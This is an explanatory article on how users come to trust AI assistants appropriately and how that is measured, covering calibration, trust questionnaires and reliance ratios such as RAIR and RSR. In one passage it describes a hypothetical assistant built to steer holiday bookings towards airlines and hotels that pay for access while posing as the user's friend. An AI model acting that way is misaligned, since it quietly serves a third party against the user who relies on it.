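# Whether users can trust AI appropriately, and how that ability is assessed

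## What does it mean to keep control by trusting appropriately?

Appropriate trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is trust that fits what a system can do for a given task. The idea comes from human factors research, which studies how people work with machines, and it first concerned systems such as autopilots, power plants and factory controllers. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces it to the 1980s, when early studies found that users followed computerised decision aids even when the advice was clearly wrong. The same problem now arises with AI assistants such as chatbots, which give advice on almost any subject to people who often cannot check it. Bad advice does harm mainly when someone acts on it, so a user's ability to trust appropriately limits the harm that bad output can do. "Control factor" is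 a descriptive label for that ability.

### From the question to the outcome

Ruth takes tablets for high blood pressure and has had a sore back for a week. She asks an AI assistant whether she can take ibuprofen every day until the pain goes. The answer is yes, with no warning. This is bad advice for many people in her position, because ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some of the drugs that lower it.

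Several steps lie between the assistant's answer and any harm to Ruth, and she has a say at most of them. She could have asked a pharmacist instead. When she reads the answer, she may find it convincing, notice that it doesn't address her tablets, or check the leaflet that came in the box. Then she decides whether to take the ibuprofen. Even after a few days, she can stop if a home reading shows her blood pressure climbing.

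That last chance is weak because raised blood pressure usually has no symptoms, and someone who never measures it will conclude that the advice was good. Ruth would lack outcome feedback, which is information after a decision about whether the answer was correct. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which participants without such feedback found an always-wrong assistant as persuasive as an always-right one.

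Users can limit harm by rejecting wrong answers. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people ask questions like Ruth's and 50 of them get a wrong answer. If 40 of the 50 accept it, 40 people act on bad advice. If only 20 accept it, the number halves, even though the assistant is the same. If everyone rejected every answer, no one would act on bad advice, but they would also lose 950 correct answers, some of which would have sent a person to a doctor in time. Appropriate reliance therefore means both accepting the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance. Researchers calculate both sides of appropriate reliance from users' choices, with ratios such as relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR).

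Definitions of overreliance vary a little. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025), a position paper on large language models (the systems behind today's chatbots), defines it as relying on these models beyond their capabilities. By this definition, a person who uses an assistant for a task it does badly is overrelying on it even when its answer happens to be right.

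Ruth's position changes if the assistant acts for her. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) focuses on systems that plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, such as initiating a payment. If the assistant orders the ibuprofen itself, Ruth may never see a separate answer to judge. In that case, she has to use her judgment earlier, when she decides what to hand over.

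### Asking, trusting and relying

The most widely used definition of trust in this field comes from Lee and See's 2004 review of automation research, *Trust in automation*. It treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Under this definition, a pharmacist who types in Ruth's question out of curiosity, already knowing the answer, isn't trusting the system, because nothing is at risk. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) applies this point to experiments and argues that asking people whether they trust a model on some trivial task evaluates neither trust nor trustworthiness.

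Earlier writers had variously defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, or the state of depending on someone. Lee and See organised these definitions using a scheme from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude, and reliance, which here means acting on the AI's output or adopting its answer, is the behaviour. Lee and See kept the two apart because defining trust as use would mix it up with everything else that affects use, such as workload or a person's confidence in their own skill.

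Trustworthiness is how far a system deserves trust for a given task and situation. Jacovi and colleagues call a model trustworthy *to a contract*, meaning some stated thing it ought to do, if it can fulfil that contract. An assistant may be trustworthy for explaining what a drug is for but not for working out a dose, so calling it trustworthy without naming a task conveys very little. Ruth cannot observe trustworthiness directly and has only an impression of it, which *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) calls perceived trustworthiness and distinguishes from actual trustworthiness.

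The remaining term is advice seeking, the choice to ask an AI rather than another source or nobody. It sounds like a sign of trust, and often it probably is one, but Ruth's evening could go several ways:

- She asks the assistant with no faith in it at all, just to have something to compare with what the pharmacist tells her tomorrow.
- She thinks the assistant would get it right and doesn't ask, because her sister is a nurse and is sitting in the kitchen.
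- She believes the answer and does nothing about it, since there is no ibuprofen in the house. Lee and See describe operators in the same position, who trust an automatic system and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it.
- She doubts the answer and takes the tablet anyway, because it is eleven at night and her back hurts. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people select among AI advisers, points to earlier work in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system.
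- She never asks an AI anything, and acts on an AI-written summary that appeared above her search results.

In each of these versions, the assistant may or may not be trustworthy. This makes appropriate trust hard to study from the outside. A chat log records that Ruth asked, and perhaps that she wrote "thanks". *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users scrutinise answers in real conversations, acknowledges that such records leave private beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved. Scharowski and colleagues similarly conclude that a study that measures only reliance, which is a behaviour, has not measured trust.

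### How well trust fits

Lee and See began with accidents. Pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. To cover all of these cases in one account, Lee and See described the fit between trust and capability in three ways.

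Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the system can do. On a graph with capability along the bottom and trust up the side, good calibration is the diagonal line. Points above the line represent overtrust, and points below it represent distrust.

Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. Suppose one assistant answers 60% of drug questions correctly and a newer one 95%, and Ruth expects 75% from the first and 80% from the second. She rightly expects more from the newer assistant, but only 5 points more, when the actual difference is 35. She therefore overtrusts the older assistant and undertrusts the newer one. Her average expectation is 77.5%, the same as the assistants' average accuracy, so a study that compared only averages would miss both errors.

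Specificity describes how closely trust is tied to particular functions and circumstances. With high functional specificity, Ruth trusts an assistant more for some tasks than for others. She might accept its account of what causes back pain but double-check its answers about combining medicines. With low functional specificity, she has a single opinion of the whole system. Temporal specificity means that her trust should shift when something changes what the system can do at that moment, which may be an update or the details in her question. For example, the assistant can answer better if Ruth lists her tablets.

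These distinctions are useful because a general-purpose assistant's reliability varies much more from task to task than an autopilot's. A user can judge its overall reliability well and still be badly wrong about the one question that matters. Calibrated trust, also called appropriate trust, therefore has to match the system's trustworthiness and change as that trustworthiness changes. Most of the research treats this as the goal, though whether it is the right one is disputed.

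Lee and See name three kinds of information that appropriate trust should be based on: performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). People infer one from another, for instance when they take a run of good answers as a sign that the method behind them is sound. Trust based on only one of the three tends to be volatile.

The evidence in Lee and See's review mostly suggests that trusting people are not in greater danger than others. Studies of trust between people found that high-trust individuals were no more gullible than others, and one found that they predicted other people's trustworthiness better. In a 1993 experiment with automation, participants who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, against 18.7% for those who scored low. This rather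 surprising result comes from a single condition, and Lee and See suggest only tentatively that trusting people may be better at adjusting. Still, it counts against using a person's general readiness to trust as a measure of how well they judge.

### Misuse and disuse

Lee and See call the two failures misuse and disuse, terms they took from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 divided human dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring properly or bias their decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse. Overtrust tends to produce misuse and distrust tends to produce disuse, though as Ruth's evening illustrates, a person's behaviour doesn't always match their attitude.

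Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to a cause that also applies well to assistants. False alarms teach people to ignore warnings, and designers often cause this by forgetting how rare the danger is. If 10 questions in every 1,000 are dangerous, even an assistant that attaches a warning to all 10, and mistakenly to only 5% of the other 990, will give about 50 false warnings, or five out of every six. A user who learns to skip over "please consult a doctor" is responding sensibly to what she has seen.

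In this vocabulary, designers and managers commit abuse when they automate a function without due regard for how people will then perform, and give people whatever tasks remain. Parasuraman and Riley held that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. A modern example might be a health service that replaced its telephone nurses with a chatbot, leaving Ruth nobody to check with.

The same group of people can rely on AI both too little and too much. In a question-answering task in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), which studied how users' trust affects their reliance on AI assistance, participants had an underreliance rate of about 41% and an overreliance rate of about 35%. Advice to trust AI more would probably have reduced underreliance and increased overreliance, and advice to trust it less would have done the reverse, because neither helps people judge which answers to rely on.

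### Trust with the right cause

A person's trust can match a system's quality by luck, so Jacovi and colleagues classify trust by its cause. They call trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted if something else does.

Their main example is a polished interface. Companies with large budgets tend to produce both good-looking software and accurate models, but the look of the software does not make the model accurate. If Ruth trusts her assistant because it seems professional, her trust is unwarranted, even if the assistant is excellent. Her trust does no harm for now, but if the company quietly swaps in a cheaper and worse model behind the same screen, she will trust it just as much. Jacovi and colleagues cite a study of doctors in which an interface could increase confidence in a tool without significantly increasing accuracy.

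The definition leads to a test. Researchers measure how much people trust the system, change its real quality by handicapping it or replacing it with one that is always right, and then measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of the original trust was warranted. A questionnaire given only once cannot show this, because warranted and unwarranted trust may produce the same answers. Expertise does not guarantee that trust is warranted. In one experiment that Jacovi and colleagues cite, even data scientists developed unwarranted trust in models whose mathematics they partly understood.

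Trust can be warranted in two ways. Intrinsic trust arises when a user understands how the system reasons and finds that its reasoning fits what good reasoning on the subject should look like. Extrinsic trust comes from the system's behaviour, such as a long record of correct answers or good results on a well-designed test. Ruth is unlikely to gain intrinsic trust, because she doesn't know what good reasoning about drug interactions looks like, and a clear explanation would not change that. She can gain extrinsic trust, for example through an expert who has examined the assistant, but only if the examination covered questions like hers.

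Likewise, if an assistant cannot do a task, the user should distrust it for that task, and for that reason. The terminology is unsettled. Scharowski and colleagues equate warranted trust with calibrated trust, while Mehrotra and colleagues found no agreed definition of appropriate trust. They list "justified", "optimal" and "meaningful" trust among the related terms.

### Competent, and on whose side?

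So far the worry has been that the assistant gets things wrong. In their chapter on trust, Gabriel and colleagues add the worry that it may not serve the user's interests and values. They distinguish between competence trust and alignment trust. Competence trust is the user's trust that an assistant has the skills to do what it should do. Alignment trust is the user's trust that the assistant, or the company behind it, has the right motives and commitments towards them.

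Misplaced competence trust is the more familiar problem, and it is worst where people know too little to challenge an answer, as many do when they let an assistant manage their finances. Alignment trust can be misplaced by accident or by design. The chapter's accidental example is a medical assistant whose developers fine-tuned it on a Reddit forum where non-experts discuss illness. Its advice may sound compelling but be unsafe, and a user may expect it to be committed to her health as a doctor would be, although it has no professional duty to her. In the deliberate example, a user thinks of the assistant as a trusted friend who books holidays to suit her tastes, but it is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for privileged access.

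The holiday case is harder for a user to catch. The flight exists, the price is correct, and the hotel has a pool. Checking the answer for errors, as Ruth does with the leaflet, would find none, because the fault lies in what the assistant left out. To notice it, the user would need to know what the system optimises for. Because developers know this and users generally don't, Gabriel and colleagues look beyond the individual user, to evidence that developers publish about their systems and to outside bodies that can hold developers to account.

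Some philosophers object to speaking of trust in machines. They argue that we can rely on a machine, in the sense of predicting what it will do, but that trust involves expectations about motives and commitments, which a machine doesn't have. Gabriel and colleagues keep the word in a broad sense, partly because users do experience the relationship as one of trust, and partly because trust in an assistant can derive from trust in its makers. They accept that the objection rightly directs attention to the people who build the assistant. Their position seems reasonable, at least for the holiday booking, where the motives at issue belong to a company.

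### The control factor, and who wants it assessed

Researchers in this field use the terms "trust calibration" or "appropriate reliance." "Control factor" is not a standard term, and it is not meant to introduce a new theory. It is unrelated to a control variable, which researchers hold constant in an experiment, or a control group, which does not receive the treatment being studied. There is no agreed formula for calculating it.

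Keeping control by trusting appropriately is most likely to be confused with control in the everyday sense, the power to steer or stop a system. The two depend on each other. The Airbus pilots could have taken manual control, but they trusted the autopilot and did not. A user with excellent judgment about when to trust an assistant gains little from that judgment if the assistant has already paid for the flight.

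A user's ability to trust appropriately also depends on the system. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) proposes a model in which the accuracy of a person's judgment depends on whether the system makes relevant cues available and whether the person detects them and uses them properly. If nothing on the screen distinguishes a solid answer from a guess, even a careful reader has little basis for telling them apart. Judgments also spread from person to person in this model, so Ruth's opinion of the assistant may come largely from her sister.

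Several bodies already ask for some assessment of this kind. The closest match is the AI Assessment Catalog of the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems, a German research institute. In *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) sort the risks of AI applications into six dimensions, one of which is "autonomy and control". They divide this dimension into two risk areas. The first covers the division of tasks between human and machine, including how users can intervene and how the system can be shut down. The second covers how well users are informed and empowered, and includes the risk of excessive trust. They say developers should analyse how far people may develop "an inappropriately high level of trust or emotional attachment", and what damage could follow.

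The catalog has good reason to treat trust as part of control. If users overestimate an application, they supervise it less, and it then operates with more autonomy than anyone intended. For example, if an employee stops reading the replies suggested by an assistant designed only to suggest them, the assistant is in practice answering customers itself. The catalog's remedies are mainly information and education, including guidance on how to verify outputs. It calls for a documented risk analysis, which is less demanding than an experiment with users, and its passage on trust covers only excessive trust.

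European law has a related but narrower requirement. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, applies to high-risk AI systems and the people assigned to oversee them. Providers must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to stay aware that they may come to rely on the output too much or without thinking, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. The same list separately covers the ability to disregard or override an output and to halt the system with a stop button, so here too the law distinguishes judgment from the power to intervene. The article doesn't directly help Ruth, who is asking a general chatbot about her back and is not an overseer in this sense.

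People can also be aware of a bias and still be subject to it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal consequences of singling out automation bias in the Act. They argue that its causes do not match the way the law divides responsibility between the providers of a system and the organisations that deploy it. For remote biometric identification, the Act requires more than awareness. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

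Companies have begun asking their own staff similar questions. In *Overreliance on AI*, a guide for product teams, Microsoft asks them to consider how the impact of overreliance differs between low-stakes and high-stakes tasks and between groups of users. The guide lists low AI literacy, lack of subject expertise, unfamiliarity with the task and high overall trust in AI as factors that raise the risk.

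## What can trust questionnaires show?

Trust is an attitude, so researchers usually measure it by asking people about it. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of publications measuring trust in AI use questionnaires. In a trust questionnaire, or scale, people rate how much they agree with a set of statements, and researchers average the ratings into a score. A good scale can show how much someone trusts a system, but researchers also need to know how well the system performs to judge whether it deserves that trust.

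### How researchers build a scale

The Trust in AI-Generated Health Advice scale (TAIGHA) suits Ruth's case because it asks lay people about one piece of health advice they have just read. In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) define trust as a willingness to follow the advice because one expects it to help, and distrust as a protective stance taken because one expects it to harm. Both include beliefs and feelings. They then used GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, to turn the definitions into 60 candidate statements. Software removed near-duplicates and statements that did not group consistently with the others, leaving 28.

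Ten experts judged whether each statement was relevant. The researchers dropped the 8 statements that fewer than eight experts approved. To be strict, they then dropped the 10 that exactly eight approved. Thirty lay people checked that the remaining 10 statements were clearly worded. Users rate each statement from 1 to 5.

| Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|
| I feel comfortable about following the AI's health advice | I feel uncomfortable with the idea of following the AI's advice |
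| The AI provides advice that should lead to better health | I think following the AI's advice could pose health risks |
| I feel a sense of trust toward the AI's advice | I feel distressed about relying on the AI's advice |
| I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice | I feel tense about taking the AI's advice into account |
| I believe the AI's advice will help me make good health decisions | The idea of trusting this AI advice makes me uneasy |

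To test the scale, Kopka and colleagues recruited 385 adults in the UK through an online panel. Each participant read one of 27 descriptions of real patients' symptoms and chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor within days, and waiting at home. They then read AI-generated advice on the case, chose again, and filled in the scale.

Factor analysis examines which answers rise and fall together. If people who agree with one of five trust statements tend to agree with the other four, a single underlying quantity, called a factor, may account for all five. In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers propose the grouping in advance and test how well it reproduces the correlations in the data. A model with one factor for trust and another for distrust fitted well, with a comparative fit index of 0.98, where 1 is the best score and the cutoff is 0.90. Each statement's loading, which is its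 correlation with its factor, was between 0.80 and 0.90. The square of the loading is the share of variation in the answers that the factor accounts for, here 64% to 81%. The two factors correlated at −0.84, so people high on one were usually low on the other, but a model with a single factor fitted clearly worse.

Reliability, in this context, means that the statements in a subscale produce similar answers. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. When the statements vary about equally, it is

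α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄),

where k is the number of statements and r̄ is the average correlation between them. The five trust statements correlated at 0.75 on average, which gives 3.75 / 4, or 0.94, the figure Kopka and colleagues report. The formula also reveals a weakness of alpha, which is that it rises as the statements become more alike. Five ways of asking whether someone is comfortable with the advice will be very reliable and rather narrow, and Kopka and colleagues acknowledge that their scale has limited breadth.

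TAIGHA's trust scores correlated at 0.67 with an established questionnaire on trust in automation and at 0.53 with one on people's general tendency to trust technology. Correlations with things that should be unrelated, such as how smoothly the text read, were no stronger than 0.19.

### From a rating to a decision

Predicting behaviour is a harder test for a trust questionnaire. Only 146 of the 385 participants first chose something other than what the AI recommended, so only they could switch to its advice. Among them, switching correlated with trust scores at 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.49) and with distrust scores at −0.19. The correlation for trust was 0.37 in an earlier version, Kopka and colleagues' 2025 preprint.

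Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common, which is about 12% for 0.35 and about 14% for the preprint's 0.37. Most of the variation in who switched therefore had to do with other things, such as what people already knew about the symptoms. Suppose 100 users have higher trust scores, 100 have lower ones, and half of the 200 switch. A correlation of 0.35 would mean that 67 or 68 of the more trusting users switched, compared with 32 or 33 of the less trusting. The groups would differ substantially, but anyone who used the scores to predict individual decisions would be wrong about a third of the time.

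Participants also filled in the scale after their second choice. Someone who has just changed her mind to follow the advice has a reason to say she feels good about it, so some of the correlation may exist because the decision influenced the rating. Kopka and colleagues also counted a switch towards the advice as reliance whether or not the advice was right, so even a perfect correlation would show only that people who trust the advice follow it.

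Other studies have found different relationships. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports an overall correlation of 0.425 between trust and following the AI's advice. But within three groups that saw different kinds of explanation or none, the correlations were −0.35, −0.17 and −0.35. This can happen when groups with higher average trust follow the AI's advice more, even though the more trusting people within each group follow it less. In *Humans vs. Robots*, trust scores were unrelated to how much participants used a robot's pointing cues.

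A general disposition to trust technology predicts even less. In the TAIGHA study, its correlation with switching was 0.07. *Adjust for Trust* cites earlier research in which such traits did not predict reliance. Asking Ruth about this particular answer would probably predict what she will do better than asking how she feels about technology.

### Scales made for automation

Most researchers use older scales. The most common, sometimes called the Trust in Automation Scale, was published by Jian, Bisantz and Drury in 2000 for automated systems. It has twelve statements, such as "I am confident in the system", which people rate from 1 to 7. Seven express trust and five express distrust. Jian and colleagues found that the two sets of ratings were almost perfect opposites, with a correlation of about −0.95, and concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of a single dimension. Many later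 researchers therefore reversed the distrust ratings and averaged all twelve.

In their validation study, Scharowski and colleagues tested whether this works for AI. They showed 1,485 people in the United States two videos each, one of a chatbot and one of an automated vehicle. Each person saw one system perform well and the other perform badly. The bad chatbot said that 50 is bigger than 5000, and the bad vehicle seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian.

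The scale easily separated good systems from bad ones. Average trust was 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one. But the data did not support treating trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single line. The one-factor model had a comparative fit index of 0.887, below the 0.95 that the researchers required, while a model with separate trust and distrust factors reached 0.952. Another measure of fit also improved but still missed its target. Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70, well short of the −1 expected of perfect opposites, and Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting a separate score for each.

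A single average would hide important differences between users. For example, one user trusts a chatbot to write poems but distrusts its scientific references, so she answers 6 to all twelve statements. Another has hardly used it and answers 2 to all twelve. With the distrust ratings reversed, their averages are 4.3 and 3.7, both close to the midpoint of 4, although the first user has definite opinions and the second has almost none.

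All the distrust statements are negatively worded, so the two factors may only reflect a difference in how people respond to negative wording. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think there are good theoretical reasons to separate trust from distrust. The same doubt applies to TAIGHA.

In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath and colleagues also tested the older scale on AI, along with a three-statement version. In one study, average trust on the full scale was 3.45 for a low-performing system and 5.05 for a high-performing one. On the short version, the averages were further apart, at 2.66 and 5.22. This sensitivity makes both versions useful for comparing groups, but *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures of competent AI use, points out that a high or low trust score alone cannot show that a user has good judgment.

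Researchers often reword old questionnaire statements for new systems without testing them again. *Perceived AI empowerment and threat in relation to university students' dependence* adapts six statements, including one that AI can provide valuable support "in most situations". Students whose trust depends on the task, as it should, may find that hard to answer. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) presents a newer scale with four parts: feelings, competence, perceived risk, and benevolence and integrity. Its scores correlate at 0.44 with how often people say they use generative AI, and at 0.38 with self-reported tendencies towards addiction. The correlation with use doesn't show whether that use is sensible.

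### The same rating for different systems

Suppose Ruth and her colleague Omar use different assistants, and both average 4 out of 5 on the trust statements. Both also estimate that their assistant would answer 80 of 100 questions about medicines correctly. Ruth's assistant gets 60 right and Omar's gets 95. Ruth expects 20 too many correct answers, so she is likely to act on some answers that she should have checked. Omar expects 15 too few, so he may reject good advice. Because their questionnaire scores are the same, the scores can't show that Ruth trusts her assistant too much and Omar trusts his too little.

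The comparison works because both users also gave a number of correct answers, which a trust rating doesn't provide. A 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes 80% if it is divided by five, but 75% if it is measured as a share of the distance from the bottom of the scale to the top. If an assistant is right 77% of the time, the user appears slightly too trusting under the first method and not trusting enough under the second. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for calibrating trust while a system is running, identifies the same difficulty. The difference between a trust score and a capability score depends on both scales, and neither is tied to anything outside the method that produced it. The capability score may also be too general. For example, an assistant's benchmark result is weak evidence of how well it answers questions about taking ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets.

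Researchers can avoid the conversion by varying how trustworthy a system is and measuring how much people rely on it. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes this as a typical test of appropriate trust, although the test measures people's behaviour rather than their attitude towards the system.

### Ratings against measured performance

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), compared trust ratings with performance. They asked 418 lay users in the UK to judge a system that predicts whether a mark on the skin is melanoma. Each participant evaluated 15 cases, each with an image, the system's melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was likely to be, and a map of the areas that influenced it. Participants then used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness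 and its accuracy. The top 10% at estimating accuracy could earn a £1.50 bonus, which did not depend on how much trust they reported.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five introductions, which ranged from no examples to a warning that small distortions of an image could change the prediction. They also assigned each participant to one of five sets of cases, and the system's performance differed between sets. Because the researchers knew the correct diagnoses, they could calculate how far a participant's ratings were from the system's accuracy on those cases, and from other measures such as recall, the share of melanomas that the system caught.

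Trust averaged 70, and estimated accuracy averaged 72. In all five introduction groups, average trust did not differ significantly from the accuracy participants had experienced. Ventura and colleagues warn that this apparent calibration may be due to chance. Group averages can also hide poor calibration in individuals, since a group averages 70 if half its members say 50 and the other half say 90.

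The set of cases explained about 31% of the variance in the distance between trust ratings and performance, while the introductions added only about 3%. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that participants noticed how good the predictions were. A simpler explanation is that the distance depends on the system's performance as well as on the rating, so it would differ between sets even if every participant left every slider at 70. The set of cases explained only 6.4% of the variance in the trust ratings themselves. The study therefore provides rather weak evidence that people adjusted their trust to what they saw. It also found no sign that calibration improved over the 15 cases, although the researchers could not obtain a reliable statistical model of calibration over time.

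Participants gave almost the same answers on the three sliders for trust, trustworthiness and accuracy, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.93. This result should worry questionnaire designers most, because people filling in a form may not distinguish between ideas that researchers carefully separate.

### Trust, delegation and capability in one game

In *Quantifying Calibration*, Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025) propose measuring trust, reliance and capability on comparable scales. The paper describes a planned study of about 100 Americans and has no results yet. Players sort puzzle pieces on a conveyor belt with the help of a software agent called Otto. A practice round first sets the belt to a speed at which the player alone sorts 80% of the pieces. Three more rounds follow in random order, with Otto able to sort 20%, 50% or 80% of the pieces in time. Players decide what share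 of the work to give Otto and can change it at any time. After every 20 pieces, the game pauses and players report how much they trust Otto and how much they trust themselves.

Suppose a player rates her trust in Otto at 75 out of 100 and delegates 60% of the work to him when his capability is 50%. Her trust is 1.5 times his capability, and her reliance is 1.2 times his capability and 0.8 times her trust. She relies on Otto less than her trust rating suggests, but the share she delegates still exceeds his capability.

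However, a ratio of 1 would not necessarily be best. For example, a player might miss pieces only because the belt is too fast, while Otto sorts 80% of whatever she gives him. If she delegates 20% of the work, she can handle the rest, and together they sort 96% of the pieces. If she delegates 80% to match his capability, they sort only 84%. How much she should rely on Otto depends on her own ability as well as his. Relying on Otto is also less risky than relying on an AI assistant, because he misses some pieces but never sorts one wrongly.

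### Feeling calibrated and being calibrated

Perceived calibration is a user's belief that her trust fits the system and that she knows when to trust it. This belief can differ from actual calibration, which is whether her trust does fit. Ruth could sincerely say that she knows when to believe her assistant and still misjudge whether to believe it about ibuprofen.

In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea about perceived calibration. Each participant chose an AI system they had used and rated statements about it. People who trusted their system more also felt better calibrated (correlation 0.63), and those who felt better calibrated reported relying on AI more (correlation 0.60). Rehman states that these results do not show whether anyone's trust was justified. The survey did not measure performance or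 record which kind of system each person had in mind.

A survey at one point in time can show that people who report one thing tend to report another. Rehman proposes that explanations support understanding, which supports trust, then a sense of calibration, and finally reliance. The data fit that order but may also fit others. For example, people may come to trust a system because they already rely on it. The wording is also a problem because one of the three calibration statements, "I rely on the system appropriately", overlaps with the reliance that the calibration score is then used to predict.

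Rehman also considers the possibility that people who trust a system feel confident in their trust even when it is excessive. If so, people who overtrust AI would get some of the best scores on a survey that asked users whether they know when to trust it.

Researchers can check some of these beliefs against behaviour. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* compares students' ratings of how much the AI influenced their answers with how much they actually relied on it. It converts both measures into standard scores, which express how far each student is from the group average, and takes the difference. This can identify students who underestimate their reliance more than their classmates do, but if all of them underestimated it by the same amount, every difference would be zero.

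## How is appropriate reliance calculated from users' choices?

Researchers can give users a mixture of right and wrong AI advice and count what they accept, rather than asking how much they trust the AI. A user whose final answer matches the AI's may have followed it or may have thought the same all along, so most experiments ask users for an answer before the AI gives one.

### Answer, advice, second answer

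A participant answers a question alone, sees advice, and then keeps or changes the answer. This procedure comes from research on human advisers, where psychologists call it the judge-advisor system. The "judge" makes the decision and the "advisor" only recommends.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used the procedure with hotel reviews, some genuine and some written to deceive. Each of their 200 participants read 16 reviews. For each review, they classified it, rated their confidence, saw a line stating the AI's prediction, and could then change their answer. Each correct decision earned 12 cents, and participants got no feedback during the main task. The AI normally classified 86% of such reviews correctly, but the researchers chose 16 reviews of which it classified only half correctly. They did this because, at its normal accuracy, the AI would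 have made only two or three mistakes per participant, leaving very little overreliance to count.

The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight possible sequences. Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four in which the first answer and the advice agree. If Ruth already thinks daily ibuprofen is fine, the assistant confirms it, and she doesn't change her mind, no one can tell whether she relied on the assistant or on herself. If she abandons the answer they shared, she is relying on neither. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), an experiment on biased advice, leaves out the same four sequences.

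Leaving these cases out makes sense for measuring reliance, but it hides some of the harm. People often ask a question hoping for a particular answer. When an assistant wrongly confirms what Ruth already believed, she may take the tablets with more confidence, and measures based only on disagreement do not capture that change.

Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that answering first may also make people cling to their own answer, which could partly explain why participants in their study accepted so little advice. Outside the laboratory, few people write down their own answer before asking a chatbot. The researchers suggest that a statistical model could instead estimate what a person would have answered alone, but that would be an approximation too.

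### One hundred questions

Suppose Ruth takes a test of 100 questions about medicines, with three possible answers to each: safe, ask a pharmacist first, or avoid. She answers each question, sees the answer from an AI assistant that gets 70 right, and answers again. She never changes her first answer if the assistant agrees with it. Whenever her first answer and the assistant's are both wrong, they are the same.

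| First answer and advice | Questions | What Ruth does | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 30 | Keeps her answer | 30 |
| Ruth wrong, AI right | 40 | Switches on 30 | 30 |
| Ruth right, AI wrong | 20 | Keeps her answer on 8 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 68 |

Ruth would have scored 50 alone. If she had always followed the assistant, she would have scored 70. If she had picked the right answer whenever either of them had it, she would have scored 90.

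Two common measures ignore whether anyone was right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a study of how people's view of their own competence affects reliance, defines them as follows:

Agreement fraction = final answers that match the AI's / all answers

Switch fraction = switches to the AI's answer / questions with initial disagreement

Ruth's final answer matches the assistant's on the 40 questions where they agreed from the start, on the 30 where she switched to a right answer, and on the 12 where she switched to a wrong one. Her agreement fraction is therefore 82/100, or 0.82. She switched on 42 of the 60 questions where they first disagreed, so her switch fraction is 0.70.

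Suppose Omar takes the same test with the same assistant and gives the same first answers. He also switches 42 times, but he accepts the assistant's answer on all 40 questions where it is right and he is wrong, and on only 2 where it is wrong and he is right. His agreement and switch fractions are the same as Ruth's, but he scores 88.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios that distinguish these users. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the questions where the user was first wrong and the AI right, and relative self-reliance (RSR) covers those where the user was first right and the AI wrong:

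RAIR = switches to the AI's right answer / questions where the user was first wrong and the AI right

RSR = right answers kept / questions where the user was first right and the AI wrong

For Ruth, RAIR is 30/40, or 0.75, and RSR is 8/20, or 0.40. Omar's are 1.00 and 0.90.

Neither ratio means much alone. A user who accepts all advice gets a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and a user who rejects it all gets the reverse. Someone who rolls a die to decide, accepting the advice on a third of the disagreements, will get a RAIR of about 0.33 and an RSR of about 0.67. The ratios add up to 1 for anyone who accepts right and wrong advice at the same rate, so the sum is a quick check of whether a user can tell right advice from wrong. Ruth's ratios add up to 1.15 and Omar's to 1.90.

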